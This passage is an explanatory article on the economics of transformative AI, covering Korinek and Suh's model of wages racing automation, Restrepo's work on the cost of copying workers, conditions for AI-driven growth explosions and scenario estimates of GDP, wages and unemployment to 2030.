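So far the example has held capital fixed. But automation raises the return on capital, which encourages people to invest, and more capital makes workers scarce again. Tripling capital when Φ is 0.5 raises the wage from 1 to 2.25. Wages therefore depend on whether saving adds capital fast enough to keep up with automation.

To study the long run, Korinek and Suh assume that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so there are always some tasks left, but fewer and fewer. With their parameters, capital can keep growing by at most 18 percent a year. In a highly automated economy, a unit of capital produces 0.50 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.10 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience leaves 0.36, and a preference for smooth consumption halves this to 0.18.

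What happens to wages depends on the speed of automation:

- Up to 9 percent of remaining tasks a year, automation is the bottleneck and wages grow at twice its speed. At 1 percent, they grow by 2 percent a year. At 9 percent, they grow by 18 percent, the fastest possible.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, capital is the bottleneck. Wages still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes. At 15 percent, they grow by 6 percent a year.
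- Above 18 percent, capital can't keep up and the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital.

The March 2024 text states that the labor share goes to one in the middle range. This must be a slip. Output in that range grows by 18 percent a year and wages grow more slowly, so the labor share goes to zero.

If task complexity has no upper limit, full automation never arrives, but wages can still collapse if the harder tasks become scarce too quickly. In the abstract of the March 2024 text, Korinek and Suh therefore make lasting wage growth depend on a "sufficiently thick infinite tail" of complex tasks. In the abstract of the NBER version, they write instead that automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly". The two conditions are much the same in the model, because with a thicker tail, a given advance in the automation index covers a smaller percentage of the remaining tasks, which slows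 automation. The newer wording is easier to test because nobody can observe the tail directly.

If human abilities do have an upper bound, machines eventually do everything, and the wage collapses however much people save.

### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures. In all of them, machines can already do 60.8 percent of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, *A* is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.5. They chose the first two numbers so that workers start with about 66 percent of income. The output formula gives a starting wage of about 1.40. If wages collapse, they fall 64 percent, to 0.50.

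| Scenario | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual: machines take over 1 percent of remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rises roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Growth accelerates to 18 percent a year | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | Growth accelerates sooner | Collapses after about three years |
| Burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Growth accelerates early | Collapses, then recovers from about year nine |

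The first three are the scenarios from Korinek's 2023 essay.

By a rough calculation, wages collapse before AGI because labor stops being scarce before machines can do every task. In the five-year scenario, the share of tasks machines can do rises steadily from 61 to 100 percent, reaching 84 percent after three years. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, labor stops being scarce when that share reaches 82 percent. New capital delays this only slightly. Ignoring depreciation, people would have to invest 16 percent of output at the start to keep the wage steady. Less than two years later, with machines able to do 75 percent of tasks and 5 units of capital per worker, they would have to invest 61 percent. In the 20-year scenario, they would have to invest 4 and 15 percent at the same levels of automation and capital.

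In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but some tasks remain out of reach, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Once there is enough capital for the automated tasks, workers on the remaining ones become scarce again. This scenario would require very different policy, because workers would need support for several years rather than permanently. Workers could hardly tell which scenario they were in while their wages were falling.

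These simulations are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 percent growth rate follows directly from the chosen parameters. If a unit of capital produced 0.30 units of output a year instead of 0.50, growth after AGI would be 8 percent. Growth of 18 percent also requires people to save 56 percent of output, far more than any large economy saves today.

The effect of further automation also depends on where the economy starts. With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage would peak when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks, so the simulated economy starts just past its peak and any further gain has to come from new capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) instead estimates that more automation would raise average wages in the actual economy, because the labor share is still above the level that maximizes wages. That level also depends on the amount of capital per worker. The American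 labor share had already fallen from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Economists therefore disagree about whether the next step of automation would help or hurt the average worker.

Wages could fall below 0.50. Korinek and Suh assume that a person can do a task without any capital. The blog post *Wages under superintelligence* instead considers people who need tools and have to compete for them with a superintelligence that makes better use of every unit of capital. People could then no longer afford the tools and would earn only what they can produce with their bare hands.

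### Work that stays human

Reserving even a few "nostalgic" jobs for people, such as priest or judge, can greatly raise wages in Korinek and Suh's model. With the simulation's parameters, if society reserves 10 percent of tasks for people forever, capital grows about 19-fold and the wage settles at 13.7, nearly ten times its starting level. If society reserves nothing, the wage collapses to 0.50 and stays there. The smaller the reserved share, the higher the wage can eventually go, as long as the share stays above zero.

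The prediction of collapse therefore depends entirely on the last few tasks. Korinek and Suh give two reasons why society may not reserve them for people forever. If machines become demonstrably fairer than human judges, it will be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. And if robots become indistinguishable from people, customers may not know which they are paying for, though society could require robots to identify themselves. The calculation also assumes that everyone can do the reserved work, but few people can become judges.

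A government could also slow automation. To maximize wage growth in the 20-year scenario, it would let automation run freely until about year 14 and then limit it to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but it compounds until the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced. By then, even a modest tax on the output of a fully automated economy would raise enough to pay workers more than they earn on the slower path, so redistribution becomes the better policy, as it does with steering.

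### Scarce minerals, scarce chips and unequal skills

Fixed factors make the outlook worse here too. Korinek and Suh add an input such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of output, to the business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. As machines multiply, each has fewer minerals to work with, so the return on capital falls until further investment isn't worthwhile. Automation continues, however, and overtakes the stock of capital. The wage and the return on capital both end up at 0.14, and output stops growing. This version holds technology constant. Automated research could restart wage growth, but Korinek and Suh leave open whether it would outweigh the drag from fixed factors.

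Computer chips can be scarce for a while even if their supply can grow. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a group of tasks, firms don't yet have the chips to do them, so people keep doing them and each unit of computing capacity earns as much as a worker. As firms install more chips, wages fall until machines do all of these tasks. Wages then rise again, because additional chips no longer displace anyone and make the remaining human work more valuable. The exceptional return on chips also disappears. A fall in wages during an AI investment boom could therefore be temporary.

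Average wages also hide large differences between workers. Korinek and Suh consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. Once the automation index passes a worker's limit, that worker competes with machines, while workers whose limits are still above the index become more valuable. Over time, a shrinking group of superstars could earn ever more, and everyone else only the return on a unit of capital. The loss is greatest for people with the most training. Korinek and Suh put the displaced workers' wage at 0.50 throughout, but a unit of capital earns only about 0.16 at the start of the simulations. The model therefore implies that the first workers displaced would earn less than everyone does after full automation.

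### What it costs to copy a worker

Pascual Restrepo of Yale takes up the same question in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter for that year's NBER workshop. He assumes that computers can eventually do all work, that computing power grows without limit, and that copying each kind of work takes a certain amount of computation. Wages then settle at the value of that computation. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of computation, and each unit could produce $1 of output elsewhere, the nurse earns $50 an hour however rich the economy becomes. Labor's share of income therefore tends toward zero.

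The result resembles Korinek and Suh's but covers more cases. In their model, a task's complexity determines when machines take it over, but every automated task requires the same amount of capital. Restrepo lets that amount vary, so people whose work takes more capital to copy remain better paid. The two papers aren't fully independent, since Restrepo acknowledged in a July 2025 draft that Korinek and Suh had influenced the chapter. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as firms collect data, and wages can also stagnate if tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

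Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy and logistics are bottleneck work, and hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Computers must eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited and any kind left entirely to them would hold back everything else. People may keep supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computation would cost.

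Restrepo doubts that a preference for human service changes this. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to a machine that is as skilled as the world's best therapists and available at any hour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that no amount of computation can replace humans in some work, such as sport, where people watch athletes because they are human.

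Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as in an economy where computers do no work. This is consistent with the fall from 1.40 to 0.50 in Korinek and Suh's simulations, because the wage without any automation is also 0.50. Earlier automation had raised the wage to 1.40, and full automation removes that gain. Thompson and colleagues also criticize Restrepo's baseline, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain if the comparison started from today's partial automation.

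The path of wages depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when someone works it out. Korinek and Suh's economy starts in the second situation, with enough capital to automate each task as soon as machines can do it.

Restrepo's figures suggest that computing power could be scarce for a long time. The world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs an estimated 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, so together the computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. This comparison isn't a forecast, because better algorithms could do the same work with far less computation than a brain uses. But cost can delay automation even where the technology exists. Thompson and colleagues cite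 a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

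## AI that does research, and the economy to 2030

If machines take over research as well as production, they can speed up the technological progress that the rest of the economy depends on. Korinek has written about this as an economist who uses AI in his own work and as a growth theorist.

### AI as an economist's assistant

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Korinek circulated an NBER paper on what language models could do for economists. In the journal version, *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023), he tries them on small tasks in six areas: generating ideas, writing, background research, coding, data analysis and mathematics. He rates summarizing and editing text as highly useful and writing code as useful. He rates searching the literature and deriving equations as experimental, the lowest rating, because the models of the time made up references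 and got the algebra wrong. The ratings are one user's impressions of systems now long out of date.

Korinek's June 2024 update to the guide, *LLMs Level Up* (Korinek, 2024), noted that one of Google's models could take in about 1,500 pages at once. The December update, *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason* (Korinek, 2024), added models that reason through a problem and workspaces where a person and an AI system edit the same document. In August 2025, *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025) explained how to build agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. Korinek's example agents fetch data, write and debug statistical code, and review literature, though he had put literature search at the bottom of his scale two years earlier. An economist who can't program can build an agent in minutes by describing it in plain English.

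In 2023 Korinek expected language models to produce more and more of the content of research. Economists' comparative advantage would then lie in choosing questions, judging the answers and giving feedback, much as a supervisor does with a student. He didn't expect this division of labor to last forever. His argument about horses and engines also implies that a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good pay.

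### When research feeds on itself

Automating production can speed up growth even if people still do all the research, because machines can then build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find this in most of the models they review. Automating research could cause a growth explosion, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Korinek and Suh's condition for one is

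Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Γ (gamma) is the share of research that machines do, and Φ (phi) is their share of production. θ (theta) measures how much past ideas help researchers find new ones. Past ideas have no effect when θ is zero, and a negative θ means new discoveries are harder to find because researchers have already made the easy ones.

One can check the condition by tracing the effects of a one percent improvement in technology. Output rises by one percent, people invest the gain, and the additional capital raises output again. If Φ is 0.6, these rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent more capital. If machines do a share Γ of research, research effort then rises by 2.5 × Γ percent. But keeping the more advanced technology growing at the same rate takes 1 − θ percent more research. If θ is zero, growth therefore accelerates when Γ is above 0.4. If θ is −2, research would have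 to rise by 3 percent just to keep technology growing at the same rate, and even full automation raises it by only 2.5 percent.

The pessimistic value is close to what the evidence suggests for the economy as a whole. In their 2026 scenarios, Korinek and colleagues use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that corresponds to a θ of about −2.1. At that value, growth would explode only once machines did all research and more than two thirds of production.

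### Better chips and better algorithms

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, reaches a much lower threshold by treating AI software and computer chips as separate technologies. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers. Better chips can also run more AI workers, and higher output pays for more chips. Some of these AI workers then do research on algorithms and chips.

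Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks that workers do today, if it does the same share in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Chip research matters most because returns to research have diminished much more slowly there than elsewhere. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

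By a rough calculation using Korinek and Suh's condition, machines would have to take over about 65 percent of workers' tasks in production and research without the extra loops, five times as many as with them. This assumes that there is only one kind of technology, with θ at −2.1, that ordinary capital already earns 40 percent of income, and that people do all the research.

The 13 percent also depends on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which means that plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI workers became a million times as numerous on 13 percent of tasks while human work on the rest stayed the same, output would rise to six times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by at most 15 percent, however many AI workers there were. Korinek uses 0.5 both in the simulations with Suh and in the scenarios to 2030, so his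 most explosive result rests on an assumption he doesn't make elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, which makes the speed of further automation more important than the share of tasks already automated.

Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to take off. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years. If output first doubled in a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would become infinite after two years. Real output can't become infinite, so a singularity marks the point where the model no longer describes an economy.

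Korinek told Cole three years, half the six years in the paper, and gave no assumptions in the interview to explain the difference. Both periods start on the day AI research is fully automated, and the six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks. Three years is therefore best read as a fast case and not as the paper's main result.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the separate objection that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, since someone has to train the new model or build the new chip plant. Output can reach infinity in finite time only if that delay shrinks rapidly toward zero. Otherwise, growth may still be faster than exponential, but there is no singularity.

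### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the September 2026 working paper from Anthropic's institute, covers a much shorter period. Korinek and colleagues treat the 62 percent of American workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) as exposed to AI, and everyone else, from nurses' aides to electricians, as not exposed. Data on how people use Claude suggest that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's work tasks. Drawing on Census Bureau surveys of firms, the economists assume that people used it for a tenth of that work. They also assume the values for 2030.

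| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The model produces these results for the start of 2030.

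| Outcome | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
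| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the paper gives no reason to treat the substantial case, in the middle of the table, as the most likely. Current statistics can't show which scenario is most likely either, because the three paths start from the same point in mid-2026 and hardly separate until after 2027. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and financial crises, so the "extreme" scenario isn't a worst case.

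In the substantial case, AI does 12 percent of work, and its gain is 57 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labor's share of costs is 0.6, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 percent. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 14 percent larger than without AI.

Whether the average worker gains depends on how readily that capital appears, as in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and saving. In the main results, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme case would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. Even in the substantial case, it would be 1.6 percent lower. The economists admit that their figure is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that much of the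 new capital is computing power, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two. This is reasonable for data centers, but the figure is assumed rather than measured.

Unemployment depends on how fast pay adjusts. The model assumes that the gap between cognitive workers' actual wage and the wage at which everyone would have a job shrinks by half each year. In the extreme case, if pay adjusted at once, there would be almost no additional unemployment, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, they would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be out of work.

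Both kinds of loss could be larger than the model shows. Laid-off workers spend less, which can put other people out of work, and the model leaves out this fall in demand. In the model, a former accountant who becomes an electrician also earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, although displaced workers who change occupation usually take a large pay cut.

### Why automated research hardly matters by 2030

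Korinek and colleagues call it surprising that faster research adds so little to growth. In the extreme case, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek co-wrote this paper and the one on growth explosions in the same year, and the papers reach different results because their models are built differently.

In the scenarios, research receives the same share of GDP with AI as without it, rising from 3.5 percent in 2024 to about 4.1 percent in 2030. AI increases research only by making the economy larger, so an economy about a third larger does about a third more research. Since the stock of ideas grows at less than 2 percent a year, a third more research adds only about half a percentage point to that growth at first, and less as new ideas become harder to find. If the additional research continued for decades, it would make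 the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger.

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, a loop drives the explosion: research produces better AI, which does more research. The scenarios lack this loop because they treat AI's capabilities as inputs that research can't change. If AI did begin to improve itself, a user would have to enter the result by hand, as higher numbers in the first table. The economists acknowledge this and describe their estimate as probably a lower bound. The small effect is therefore not evidence against an explosion. The extreme scenario may also already include some of the gains from self-improving AI.

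### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults what AI could already do and what they expected it to do in the future. About a quarter thought it could already build and maintain a software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, and another 40 percent said it never would.

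The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. By the median estimate, AI would cut the time such work takes by about a third, and a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial case.

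This agreement is weaker than it looks. Nobody asked the respondents about GDP or unemployment, and only 3,259 of them, fewer than a third, answered every question the calculation needs. The economists also took the remaining settings, including the supply of capital, from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results toward that scenario. Opinions varied widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time on suitable work and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time.

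### Who gets the extra third

In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI. Labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. The economist Alex Tabarrok highlights this result in a blog post, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026). He argues that labor income can hold steady or rise even as labor's share falls, and that growth makes it affordable to compensate those who lose.

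The arithmetic is right, but the near-equality happens to result from the assumed supply of capital. With the scarcer capital described above, labor income would be 17 percent lower than without AI, because labor would get 41.2 percent of an economy 1.213 times as large. If capital were available without limit at the usual return, labor income would be 17 percent higher than without AI.

The total also hides a large shift of income from cognitive workers to other workers. If GDP without AI is 100, cognitive workers earn about 37, other workers 23 and the owners of capital 40. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 26, other workers 34 and the owners of capital 73. Workers' combined income stays about the same, and the owners of capital receive the entire increase in GDP. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the combined cost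 of Social Security and Medicare. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic because much of the adjustment can happen without anyone losing a job, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. If a career lasts 40 years, a quarter of cognitive workers would retire within ten years, more than the 21.5 percent fall in cognitive employment. But only about 9 percent would have retired by 2030, and he concedes that retirement won't help much by then. He also proposes moving taxes from wages to consumption, so that owners of capital pay more of the tax. His precedents for rapid compensation are American unemployment benefits in 2020, at about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Britain's payment to slaveowners after abolition, at about 5 percent. Both were well below 9 percent of GDP, and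 neither was permanent.

Compensation is hardest to afford when AI replaces many workers but does their work only a little better. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but restoring cognitive workers' income would use up 84 percent of the gain. Tabarrok's reassurance holds in the extreme scenario because AI is so productive there.

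He also extends the scenarios to ten years and finds that workers as a group would need a transfer only in the modest scenario. The economists themselves stop at 2030, largely because the model doesn't include advances in robotics. In the extreme scenario, total labor income holds up because pay rises by a third in jobs that AI can't do, many of them manual. If capable robots arrived within those ten years, they would compete for those jobs.
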